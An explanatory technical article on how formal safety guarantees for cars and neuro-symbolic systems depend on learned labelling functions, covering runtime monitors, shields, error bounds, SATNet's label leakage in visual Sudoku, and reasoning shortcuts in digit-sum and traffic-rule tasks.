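# Learned perception and labelling functions in formally guaranteed AI systems

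## What a formal guarantee covers and where its predicates come from

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system follows a stated rule under stated assumptions. Formal methods, the discipline behind such proofs, developed around computer chips and software, where engineers can write down exactly what the system is and what counts as a fault. Over the past decade, researchers have applied formal methods to cars, aircraft, robots and software agents that depend on trained neural networks. The rules for these systems use words such as "collision", "red light" and "harm". In operation, a trained classifier usually decides from images or text when such a word applies. The proof assumes those decisions are correct, so the guarantee depends on a classifier that the proof does not cover.

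### From the camera to the brake

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies a simulated car that follows another car under the rule "never collision". Two neural networks process each image from the car's camera. YOLO finds objects such as vehicles, and LaneNet finds lane markings. This gives two numbers, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's offset from the middle of its lane. A conventional software controller turns these numbers into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, the camera produces the next image, and the cycle repeats.

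Given the distance and offset, engineers can use familiar methods to define the set of unsafe states (the gap to the vehicle ahead is zero, or the offset exceeds half the lane width) and prove that the controller keeps the car out of that set. The proof assumes a perfect observer, a function that returns the true distance and offset in every state. YOLO and LaneNet are not perfect observers. Rain and fog increased their errors, and in one simulated scene the detector failed to find a vehicle on the road at all. Miao and colleagues collected 45 scenarios in which the car with the real networks broke its safety rule. Even a correct control proof does not apply to these scenarios, because its assumption fails.

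A predicate, which formal texts call an atomic proposition, is a named statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "collision" or "the light is red". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) identifies each proposition with the set of states that satisfy it. For a car, "collision" is the set of all states in which the car touches something it should not.

The labelling function maps each state to the set of predicates that hold there. For a car waiting at a red light behind a van, it returns "light red" and "vehicle ahead", and leaves out "collision". No car has access to this function. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that practical labelling functions are necessarily noisy. At an intersection, for example, the car must judge from obstructed cameras and laser scanners whether a pedestrian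 is crossing and what colour the light is. A learned labeller is used in place of the true function. In the example, it consists of the two networks and the threshold that turns an estimated distance into "too close".

A trace is the sequence of these label sets, one per time step. A specification is a formal statement of which traces are allowed. Engineers usually write it in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G ("always") requires the formula after it to hold at every step, so "never collision" becomes G(not collision). For an automatic emergency brake, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a rule that adds a safety margin: whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any object must exceed a fixed minimum. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, similarly define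 a safety property of a software agent's plan as a temporal-logic formula over propositions drawn from its actions and states.

Such a rule is a *safety* specification in the technical sense if every trace that breaks it does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. An example is "the car never collides", since later driving cannot undo a collision. The definition excludes "the car eventually arrives", because at any finite point the car may still arrive.

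A runtime monitor is a program that checks the trace while the car drives and reports violations. At any moment it has only the trace so far, so the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) allow it three outputs: true, false and "?". On an open-ended drive without a crash, a monitor of "never collision" with no other knowledge of the system outputs "?" at every step.

A shield is a program that prevents violations of a specification by blocking or replacing actions that could lead to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which the car can no longer stop in time. Finding those states requires a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the world, which here would include the braking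 distance at each speed. The model may be coarse as long as it is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real car might do. An algorithm uses the specification and the world model to compute the shield in advance, as the winning strategy of a game against the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the shield correct for the labels that the labelling function assigns to the actual states, but their theorem does not account for wrong labels.

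### The basic bound

How much of the guarantee still holds when labels can be wrong? Consider a drive with a horizon of T steps. Applying the labelling function to the actual states gives the true trace, and applying the learned labeller to the camera images gives the predicted trace. Suppose we have a proof that the predicted trace violates the specification with probability at most ε.

A specification is a condition on traces and on nothing else. If the true and the predicted trace are identical, the specification holds on both or fails on both. A real violation therefore requires either that the predicted trace also violates the specification or that the traces differ at some step. Adding the two probabilities gives

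P(real violation) ≤ ε + P(at least one wrong label within the horizon).

Many proofs assume a perfect observer, so they concern an idealised car and do not mention a predicted trace. The same inequality can be derived by comparing two copies of the car, one with the perfect observer and one with the networks, that start in the same state and meet the same traffic. As long as the networks' labels are correct, both controllers receive the same input and both cars behave identically. Therefore, if the car with the networks crashes and the ideal one does not, at least one label was wrong.

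No network estimates a quantity such as distance exactly, so a guarantee for such quantities has to allow some error. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind. For each time step, the paper computes a set of states that the system cannot leave while the perception error stays within a given limit. The limit may vary with the state, because a camera blurs more at high speed. If the probability that the error exceeds its limit at any point in the run is at most α, the system stays inside the computed sets for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

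The value of α comes from recorded runs, and the mathematics requires the recorded and future runs to be independent draws from the same distribution, with the same controller. A car tested in dry weather and then driven in fog violates this requirement. Statisticians call such a difference between test conditions and use a distribution shift. The first term of the bound is therefore proved, while the second is measured and subject to the usual measurement errors.

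Requiring the labeller to be right at every step within the horizon also weakens the guarantee considerably. The standard estimate of the chance of any error in a run is the sum of the chances at each step, known as the union bound. This sum is a valid upper limit however the errors depend on one another, but for that reason it tends to be too high. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also accepts a looser bound to avoid assuming independence when it combines uncertain estimates of a perception system's error rates, and notes that independence, where it can be defended, would give a tighter one. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If the labeller is wrong once in 100,000 images, the sum is 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, the inequality then places no limit on the probability of a violation.

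### Misses, false alarms and rare events

The bound counts every wrong label, including many that are harmless. Suppose a monitor checks the rule "never p", where p is "pedestrian in the car's path". The labeller can miss a pedestrian who is there or raise a false alarm about one who is not. The monitor reports a violation as soon as p appears in the predicted trace, so a real violation goes unreported only if the labeller misses the pedestrian at every step at which the pedestrian is in the path. Because false alarms cannot hide a violation, a bound on the chance of an unreported violation can use the chance of a miss as its second term instead of the chance of any labelling error.

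Which labelling error is dangerous depends on how the rule uses the predicate. For the rule "always, if the car is moving, the doors are closed", the dangerous error is reporting that open doors are closed. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) examines more generally which properties are immune to which disturbances when the channel between system and monitor loses, repeats, reorders or corrupts entries of the trace. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory rover, for example, sometimes arrive out of order. "Never p" is immune to repetition and reordering because neither changes whether p occurs in the trace. Loss and corruption can erase the only occurrence of p, and a learned labeller that misses p corrupts the trace in this way.

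Even a very low miss rate can make at least one miss likely over many hazards. Suppose the labeller misses each hazard with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of 1,000 hazards is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 63%. This figure depends on the independence assumption. Without it, the union bound gives an upper limit of 100% for the same miss rate, and if the misses always occurred together, the chance could be as low as 0.1%. Li and colleagues found that the errors of learned labellers do tend to occur together.

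False alarms start to matter once they trigger an action. A car that brakes permanently never misses a hazard, but it makes no progress. Miao and colleagues explicitly exclude this solution, though their own repair involves a milder form of the same trade-off. Their program maps each network output to a set of possible states, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. This preserved safety in 33 of the 45 bad scenarios (73%) and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. The other 12 failed because of an indirect form of the earlier weakness, since the program had learned from data which states could lie behind each output, and its sets did not always include the true state.

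When events are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is usually right. Suppose a detector catches 99% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary cases, and the event occurs once in 10,000 cases. A million cases contain 100 events, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 cases produce 9,999 false alarms, so only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about programs that watch computer networks for break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

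Whether a 1% hit rate is tolerable depends on the fallback. Suppose, for illustration, that every undetected event ends in a crash and that one needless emergency stop in 1,000 causes a crash from behind. In a million cases, the detector misses one event and its needless stops cause about ten crashes. That makes about 11 crashes, compared with 100 without the detector, so it is still well worth having. If the event occurred only once in a million cases, the same detector would prevent about one crash and cause about ten, so a shield that is certain never to permit the forbidden event can still make the car more dangerous.

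### Three ways for a label to fail

The wrong labels discussed so far are simple mistakes, such as labelling the road empty when there is a van ahead in the fog. Testers can count these mistakes if they have a record of what was really there, and include the result in the bound. Two other kinds of failure are harder to deal with.

A labeller can score well on tests while detecting something other than the property it is meant to detect. Suppose that in nearly all the images a company has collected, pedestrians stand on zebra crossings. A network that in effect detects zebra crossings will score highly for "pedestrian" on the company's tests, because the test images share the coincidence. The measured error rate is low and the bound looks good, but the network misses a person who crosses elsewhere. Testing on more images from the same collection does not reveal the problem.

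*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this semantic misalignment, along with brittleness and computational overhead, among the drawbacks of adding a learned module for each predicate. Kapoor and colleagues instead define predicates on embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a pretrained vision network produces from images. "Near the obstacle" then means that the current image's vector lies within a set distance of a reference image's vector. This definition is exact and a monitor can compute it, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is actually near the obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call a monitor semantically correct only if its verdicts match an evaluation on the true states, and they test this by comparing it with monitors that have access to those states.

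The third failure is that the predicate itself may have no settled meaning. "Collision" is fairly clear, though somebody still has to decide whether brushing against an overhanging branch counts. "Reckless" is much less clear, and "harm" has no agreed set of states at all. Where people have not settled which states a word covers, there is no true labelling function to compare the learned one with. The second term of the bound is then undefined, and better sensors or larger test sets do not fix that.

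### Why nobody can prove a pedestrian detector correct

An obvious response is to extend the proof to the classifier. Tools that prove theorems about neural networks exist, and for image classifiers they have mostly proved local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states the property in its usual form. For a network f, a given image x and a small radius r, every image x₀ within distance r of x receives the same class as x:

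for all x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ r, class of f(x₀) = class of f(x).

Both sides of the equation are outputs of the network, and no term represents what the image actually shows. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image therefore satisfies the formula for every image and radius. If the network misses the pedestrian in x, a successful proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy of x.

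Testers can pick images that a person has labelled and the network has classified correctly. The proof then extends the correct answer to a small neighbourhood of each image, which is useful against sensor noise and attackers who alter pixels. But a pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by a large amount, and the new image lies well outside the neighbourhood. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) makes the general point that local robustness limits the effect of small perturbations to fixed images but does not show which other images the network classifies correctly.

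Demanding robustness around every possible image does not help either. Seshia and colleagues include this "global" version in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, but they consider robustness insufficient unless it is linked to the purpose of the whole system. A yes-or-no classifier that met the global demand could not distinguish an empty road from a road with a pedestrian. A picture of the first can be altered in steps smaller than r until it shows the second, and if no step may change the answer, the classifier must give the same answer to both pictures.

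A proof of correctness would need a formula that identifies which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which adapts the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 to machine learning, illustrates the difficulty of writing one. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and upright, is very probably a pedestrian, but a pedestrian in a wheelchair with an arm missing and the head out of view fails this test. Being less than 8 feet tall is almost a necessary condition, but it is not sufficient, since a dustbin also meets it. Refining the conditions does not solve the main problem, which is that the formula defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", none of which has a definition over pixels. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting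 a symbol to what it stands for when every definition leads only to further symbols.

Meaningful images are as hard to define as pedestrians. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every grid of colour values is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. The specification also requires an error-free method for finding the number and position of pedestrians from the pixels, and anyone who had such a method would not need the network.

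A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) doubt that anyone can write down this property for a module that tells humans from other objects. They advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This gives the proof a clear property to establish, but the rule refers to the real distance, and the moving car has only the labeller's estimate of it. The problem of specifying correct perception therefore returns at run time.

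Engineers can sometimes use a cruder predicate. If the planner only has to avoid things, "object" may be enough in place of "pedestrian". The 2018 adaptation of ISO 26262 also describes a fallback that treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the network is unsure. Such a rule produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and it still requires the car to find objects and measure their height.

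Serrano and colleagues went furthest towards a proof of correctness, by replacing the world with an image generator. They took 10,000 simulated pictures of a lane marking, reduced to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels, and trained a network to draw the picture for a given distance and angle of the car. This generator provides an exact link between the state and the pixels, which real photographs lack. They then divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and had a solver try to prove, for each cell, that the perception network's estimate is never more than 0.25 metres off. The solver returns a proof, a counterexample or no result for each cell. A proof covers infinitely many images, but only those the generator can draw. How closely these resemble what a camera records on a road still has to be measured.

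## Visual Sudoku: a logic solver that could not learn its own symbols

Sudoku avoids most of the difficulties that arise on the road. The player fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. These rules are exact, and predicates such as "this cell contains a 7" have undisputed meanings. In visual Sudoku, the starting digits are images of handwriting, so a program needs a labelling function from pixels to digits before it can apply the rules. In 2019, a system called SATNet appeared to learn both this function and the rules from solved puzzles. Other researchers then found that its training code had been supplying the correct digits.

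SATNet seemed to have solved the symbol grounding problem, which is also why attempts to define "pedestrian" over pixels fail. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compares a system that combines symbols purely by their shape to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. He argues that the common reply, that one need only connect the system to cameras and other devices, trivialises the problem, because the hard part is picking out the objects that the symbols refer to. He proposes grounding the basic symbols in learned detectors and considers neural networks a natural candidate for learning them. SATNet has roughly this form, with a neural network that reads the images and a logic layer that works on the result.

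### A solver inside a neural network

The logic layer is based on maximum satisfiability, or MAXSAT. A MAXSAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "cell 1 is not 7, or cell 2 is not 7". The task is to choose truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Sudoku needs 729 variables, one for each combination of cell and digit. Normally a programmer writes the clauses. A neural network cannot learn them by its usual method of making small adjustments that reduce the error, because a small adjustment to a clause usually changes none of the truth values.

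Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, made the problem smooth. They replaced each variable i with a vector vᵢ of length 1 and chose one further vector, v⊤, to represent "true". The angle between the two gives the probability that the variable is true:

P(variable i is true) = arccos(−vᵢ · v⊤) / π.

This is 1 when the vectors coincide and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The layer holds the vectors of the known cells fixed and turns the others so as to minimise

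Σⱼ ‖Σᵢ sⱼᵢ vᵢ‖²,

where j runs over the clauses and sⱼᵢ is the weight of variable i in clause j. In a handwritten clause, the weight is 1 if the variable appears, −1 if its negation appears and 0 otherwise. The inner sum also includes v⊤ with weight −1, which makes it shorter when the clause holds. SATNet starts with random weights and adjusts them during training until the layer completes the example puzzles correctly. The learned weights are its version of the rules. Since they are learned and the solver is approximate, nothing guarantees that a completed grid obeys the real rules of Sudoku.

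Wang and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles in symbolic form, with an average of 36.2 cells filled in, and it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. The better of two convolutional networks, the standard type for images, solved 15.1%. When the researchers scrambled the positions of the variables in the same way for every puzzle, SATNet still solved 98.3%, so it had not relied on the layout of the grid.

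For the visual version, Wang and colleagues put a digit classifier in front of the solver. The classifier converts the image in each cell into digit probabilities, the solver uses these to complete the grid, and the two are trained together. This system solved 63.2% of the test boards, compared with 0.1% for the better convolutional network. They put the theoretical best at about 75%, because a classifier that reads 99.2% of digits correctly has a probability of 0.992^36.2 ≈ 0.75 of reading every digit on a board with the average of 36.2 given digits. They concluded that SATNet could learn the "rules of the game" directly from pictures, and the paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference.

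### Where the digits came from

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, examined the published code. During training, it compared SATNet's output with the completed grid in all 81 cells, including those filled in from the start. In symbolic Sudoku this is harmless. The solver copies the known cells into its output, they match the completed grid, and they add nothing to the error. In visual Sudoku, the value that the solver copies is the classifier's reading of an image. Comparing it with the completed grid penalises each misreading, which amounts to ordinary training on labelled digits. Chang and colleagues call this label leakage. (Concept leakage, a problem of concept bottleneck models, is something different.)

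They then excluded the given cells from the comparison and trained SATNet from ten random starting points. Its test accuracy stayed at 97.6% on symbolic puzzles but was 0% on visual puzzles, where the classifier never identified digits better than chance.

The original code also did poorly in this replication, averaging 11.9% on visual test boards because eight of the ten runs failed completely even with the leaked labels. In the two successful runs, the classifier learned to read digits while the system still solved no boards, and the solver learned Sudoku afterwards. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later attributed the failed runs to a programming error and to where in the network the code applied the labels. With both corrected, SATNet reliably solved about 66.5% of visual boards when it had labels for the given cells. Without those labels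 it still solved none and read 11.6% of the images correctly, close to the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine digits.

The result on symbolic Sudoku therefore still held, and Chang and colleagues credit it as progress in learning logical rules from examples, but the claim about images did not hold. SATNet did solve 63.2% of the visual boards, but a classifier that learned the digits from labels can solve exactly the same boards as one that worked them out from the rules. To find out which kind SATNet had, somebody had to trace which labels entered the training error and retrain the system without them.

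Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test, the MNIST mapping problem, which uses images from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier assigns each image to one of ten internal variables, and the solver has to learn which of ten output variables each one matches. Each task is easy alone, and training supplies the correct output for every image. An ordinary network without a logic layer averaged 72.1%. SATNet averaged 19.9% when both parts learned at the same, fairly high rate, and nine of ten runs did no better than chance. Lowering the classifier's learning rate raised the average to 96.3%. A different optimisation method for the classifier brought it to 98.6%, and a different output function to 99.1%. The solver also needed enough clauses and not too many spare variables. No model that Chang and colleagues tested could solve visual Sudoku without the leaked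 labels.

### Learning the digits from the rules

Learning visual Sudoku without labels for the given cells is possible in principle. If a row contains one image and eight blanks, and the solution in the training data lists the digits for the blanks, anyone who knows the rules can tell which digit the image shows. The task is difficult because the system also has to learn the rules, from boards whose images it cannot yet read.

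The solutions for the blanks are necessary here because the rules do not distinguish one digit from another. Swapping every 3 and every 7 in a correct grid produces another correct grid, and the rules permit all 9! = 362,880 ways of renaming the digits. "Without labels" in this literature therefore means without labels for the images. People still supply the names of the digits through the solutions for the blank cells.

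Topan and colleagues made SATNet work under these conditions by first training it to sort the images. A separate network, InfoGAN, divided the images into nine clusters by appearance, and about 95% of the images landed in the cluster for their digit. The researchers then trained SATNet's classifier to reproduce the clusters. The classifier could then tell a 3 from a 7, but the clusters were not yet matched to digits.

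To match them, Topan and colleagues compared the solver's output with the known solutions for the blanks. For cluster i and digit j, they computed the score

exp(−BCE(yⱼ, ŷᵢ)),

where yⱼ marks the cells that contain digit j in the solution, ŷᵢ gives the predicted probability that each cell belongs to cluster i, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch. A perfect match scores 1. Training the solver to raise the best score for each cluster teaches it some of the rules and reveals the matching at the same time. The solver filled only 22.3% of cells correctly at this stage, but that was enough to identify the digits. Topan and colleagues then fixed the matching and trained the whole system in the usual way. Finally they added a "proofreading" layer in front of the solver, which learns small corrections to its input and raised the share of solved boards from 62.8% to 64.8%.

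The final score is almost the same as the 66.5% that SATNet reached with labels for the images. Topan and colleagues present this as a solution to the symbol grounding problem for visual Sudoku. The method relies on the strong assumption that the images fall into exactly as many clusters as there are symbols and that the clusters match the symbols. It broke down when clustering accuracy fell below about 88%, which happened in four of ten InfoGAN runs. Handwritten digits suit the method well because the most obvious difference between images is the digit's shape. Photographs of roads might well cluster by time of day or weather much more readily than by whether they show a pedestrian.

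Topan and colleagues also measured how much SATNet depends on correct symbols by changing a single given digit in symbolic puzzles. The share of boards it solved fell from 96.6% to 3.2% when the altered puzzle still had a solution, and to zero when it had none.

### Learning symbols and rules together since 2023

Later systems learned to read the digits without a separate clustering step. In *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023), a network without an explicit logic solver began to read the given digits correctly after about 85 passes through the training data, around the time it began to solve the puzzles. It eventually read 99.36% of them correctly, although its training included no labels for those cells.

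In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues kept the rules separate so that people can inspect them. Their system learns a penalty for each pair of digits in each pair of cells, and an exact solver finds the grid with the lowest total penalty. During training, the system fills in missing image labels using the rules it has learned so far, starting with puzzles that have only 17 given digits. The researchers recovered all 810 pairwise constraints of Sudoku, and no others, from the penalties learned on the symbolic version of the task. Because the solver is exact, this is good reason to expect a correct answer to any symbolic puzzle. No comparable check exists for the digit classifier, which read 98.8% of images correctly.

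Defresne and colleagues report that the system solved 92.1–93.4% of visual puzzles. (Their results table is headed "Grounded", but they state in the text that the given digits had no labels.) When the solver had to accept the classifier's readings, it solved only 69.3–72.9%. The full system does better because the classifier gives the solver a score for every possible digit, so the solver can choose a less likely reading when the most likely one would break a rule. Redundant rules can therefore correct the classifier's mistakes, but only those that conflict with the rules.

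Three papers from 2026 apply similar ideas to other tasks. *XLOG* learns rules for events in surveillance video together with the predicate "close", which engineers usually define by choosing a distance threshold. A small network learns the predicate from people's coordinates, trained only on how well the resulting rules explain the events. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* explicitly excludes label leakage in its task definition. In *Think-Verify-Revise*, a vision-language model proposes Sudoku rules from a few labelled examples, and a differentiable logic network checks them. The system recovered the correct rules for three collections of handwritten characters, but such a model has probably already been trained on both digits and Sudoku, which makes it even harder to tell where the symbols came from.

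*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model that fits its training data perfectly must have learned the intended concepts and rules. Under some technical assumptions, this holds if every pair of a concept reader and a set of rules that gives the right answer on all training examples is just a renamed version of the intended pair. This condition is hard to meet when the rules are learned too. For one small task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 unintended solutions with fixed rules and about 100,000 with learned ones.

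Even fixed rules and a few labels may not be enough for a system to learn its symbols in practice. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, used 4 by 4 Sudoku boards with pictures of aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats in place of the digits. They gave the system the rules and 250 training boards, and varied how many boards came with a label for the top-left picture. With this label on every board, all eight runs learned the classes and recognised new pictures about as well as a network trained on full labels. With the label on 50 boards, two of eight runs succeeded, and with the label on five boards, one did.

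The other 13 runs satisfied every rule and every clue on all their training boards, yet they named at most 54% of the training pictures correctly, and one run named only 0.4% correctly. The clues always covered all four classes, so no consistent renaming of the classes could have satisfied the clues. The networks must have given different names to pictures of the same class, for instance by naming the few clue pictures correctly and others wrongly. Such solutions are reasoning shortcuts, which also occur when the rules are traffic laws.

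## Driving rules and digit sums learned with the wrong concepts

A car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians can follow this rule without error even if its network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, because the car stops in both cases. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gives right answers and obeys the rules but assigns the wrong meanings to the concepts. It can occur even when, as in the driving example, the rule is correct and complete, every answer in the training data is right, and the images show every combination of lights and pedestrians.

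The confusion does no harm while the car drives under the same rule, but it matters when something else relies on the predicate "pedestrian", such as a second traffic rule, a runtime monitor or a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians. That proof would guarantee only that the car stops for whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian, which might not include any people.

### The map from true to predicted concepts

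In these systems, a network predicts concepts from an image, such as a red light and no pedestrian. Fixed rules β then turn the concepts into an answer, such as "stop". Training compares only this answer with the correct one. The training data does not include the true concepts g, meaning what is really on the road.

If the network treats all images of the same situation alike, a map α from true to predicted concepts describes its behaviour. The intended map leaves everything unchanged, so α(g) = g. The system answers every training example correctly if

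β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data.

Any map other than the intended one that satisfies this equation is a reasoning shortcut.

Marconato and colleagues give four conditions under which a perfect fit to the answers guarantees correct concepts. The image must determine the true concepts, the concepts must determine the answer, and the intended map must be the only one that satisfies the equation. Splitting probability between two sets of concepts with different answers must also make the system less certain of its answer. Common systems based on probability meet this last condition. The uniqueness condition is much harder to meet, and more data of the same kind does not help. If several sets of concepts lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough, its answers can be perfect while its error on the concepts is arbitrarily large.

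### Twenty-seven ways to obey one traffic rule

A red light and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives four situations and 4⁴ = 256 maps from true to predicted situations. The car may drive on only if neither is present, so the network has to predict that situation correctly. In each of the other three, any of the three predictions that lead to "stop" gives the right action. This leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that give the right action on every input, and only one of them is intended.

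The number grows quickly because M situations with the same answer contribute a factor of Mᴹ. If the rule also requires a green light before the car may go, there are eight situations, seven of which mean "stop", and the number rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

Marconato and colleagues then move the network to an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. We assume that the ambulance must still stop for pedestrians and that the driver signals the emergency with a switch, so no network has to detect it. The table shows which reports give the right action under the ordinary rule alone and under both rules.

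| What is on the road | Ordinary rule | Reports that give this action | Emergency rule | Reports that give both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | go | neither |
| Red light only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | go | red light |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | stop | pedestrian, or both |
| Red light and pedestrian | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | stop | pedestrian, or both |
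| Number of maps | | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

Suppose the network learned from the ordinary rule alone. In an emergency, 15 of the 27 maps send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation, because they output only a red light when a person is there. Another eight never do this, but they stop the ambulance at red lights it is allowed to cross. The remaining four always produce the right action.

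Training on both rules from the start would exclude the other 23 maps. The four that remain always report pedestrians correctly, but they can still misreport the light when a pedestrian is present, because the car has to stop then whatever the light shows. A third rule that depended on the light's colour in that situation could therefore fail.

### Digit sums

Arithmetic constrains a network's concepts more than a "stop or go" decision does, but it still allows shortcuts. In the MNIST-Half task, a network reads pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, with only their sums as training labels. Only four combinations occur: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two fix the readings of 0 and 1. If the network reads every 2 as some digit a, it gets the other sums right by reading every 3 as 5 − a and every 4 as 6 − a. All readings must lie between 0 and 4, so a can be 2, 3 or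 4. The network may therefore read the digits 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2.

Adding a fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, forces a to be 2 and leaves only the intended map. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tested whether this is enough in practice. With the original four sums, none of the systems tested read more than 41.1% of the digits correctly. With the fifth, one system, NeurASP, rose from 41.1% to 97.4%, but four others stayed below 20%. Those four cannot have fitted all five sums, because the only map that fits them reads every digit correctly. The guarantee holds only for a system that fits the sums perfectly, and training can stop improving long before that.

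A larger task, MNIST-EvenOdd, uses all ten digits but pairs even digits only with even digits and odd only with odd. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) point out in *Right for the Right Reasons* that a network that reads 0 and 6 as two 3s, and 2 and 8 as two 5s, still gets both sums right. When they trained DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, on the sums, it identified 8% of the digits correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Two comparable systems identified 8% and 13%.

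Andolfi and Giunchiglia also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images that people have labelled with the permitted driving actions. The rules derive these actions from 21 concepts, including red lights and pedestrians. DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 score of 0.08, where 1 would mean no misses or false alarms.

Even a system that reads most images correctly can reach right answers through wrong concepts. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, tested trained networks on arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in 40,000 in which the answer was right but the digits were wrong. In all 94, the product of two digits was zero. If one digit is 0, misreading the other doesn't change the product, so the answer can't expose the error. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the hidden errors occurred with 7 instead.

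About two thirds of these hidden errors were ordinary mistakes rather than a result of training on answers alone. Each run had 9.4 hidden errors on average, and Xu calculated that independent misreadings at the networks' usual error rates would produce 6.2. The rule could not expose these ordinary mistakes, and testers who see only the answers would miss them too.

### Satisfying "if P, then Q" by never reporting P

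A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is satisfied whenever P is false. A network that never reports a pedestrian therefore satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, brake" without the car ever braking. A monitor that relies on the same network detects no violation.

Takemura and Inoue tested this kind of shortcut with digits. They removed the labels from all training images of a 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees shows a 9, the original shows a 6. The network still had labelled images of 9s, so it could have used the rule to learn to recognise 6s. But it could also satisfy the rule by no longer classifying rotated 6s as 9s.

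A plain network without the rule classified 67% of the rotated 6s as 9s. It recognised no upright 6s because it was trained without labelled ones. The rule was supposed to build on the ability to classify rotated 6s as 9s, but several systems almost stopped doing this when the rule was added, and they still recognised no 6s. Overall accuracy barely showed the problem because only about a tenth of the test images are 6s. DeepProbLog, for example, still classified 87.2% of all test digits correctly.

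The table compares these results with those for the five digit sums. The systems differ mainly in how they turn rules into a training signal. Semantic Loss, for example, penalises the network for giving probability to combinations that break a rule, while Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. MatLP, Takemura and Inoue's own method, encodes the rules as a matrix.

| System | Digits read correctly after training on five sums | Rotated 6s not read as 9s | Upright 6s recognised |
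|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 97.4% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| MatLP | 68.3% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

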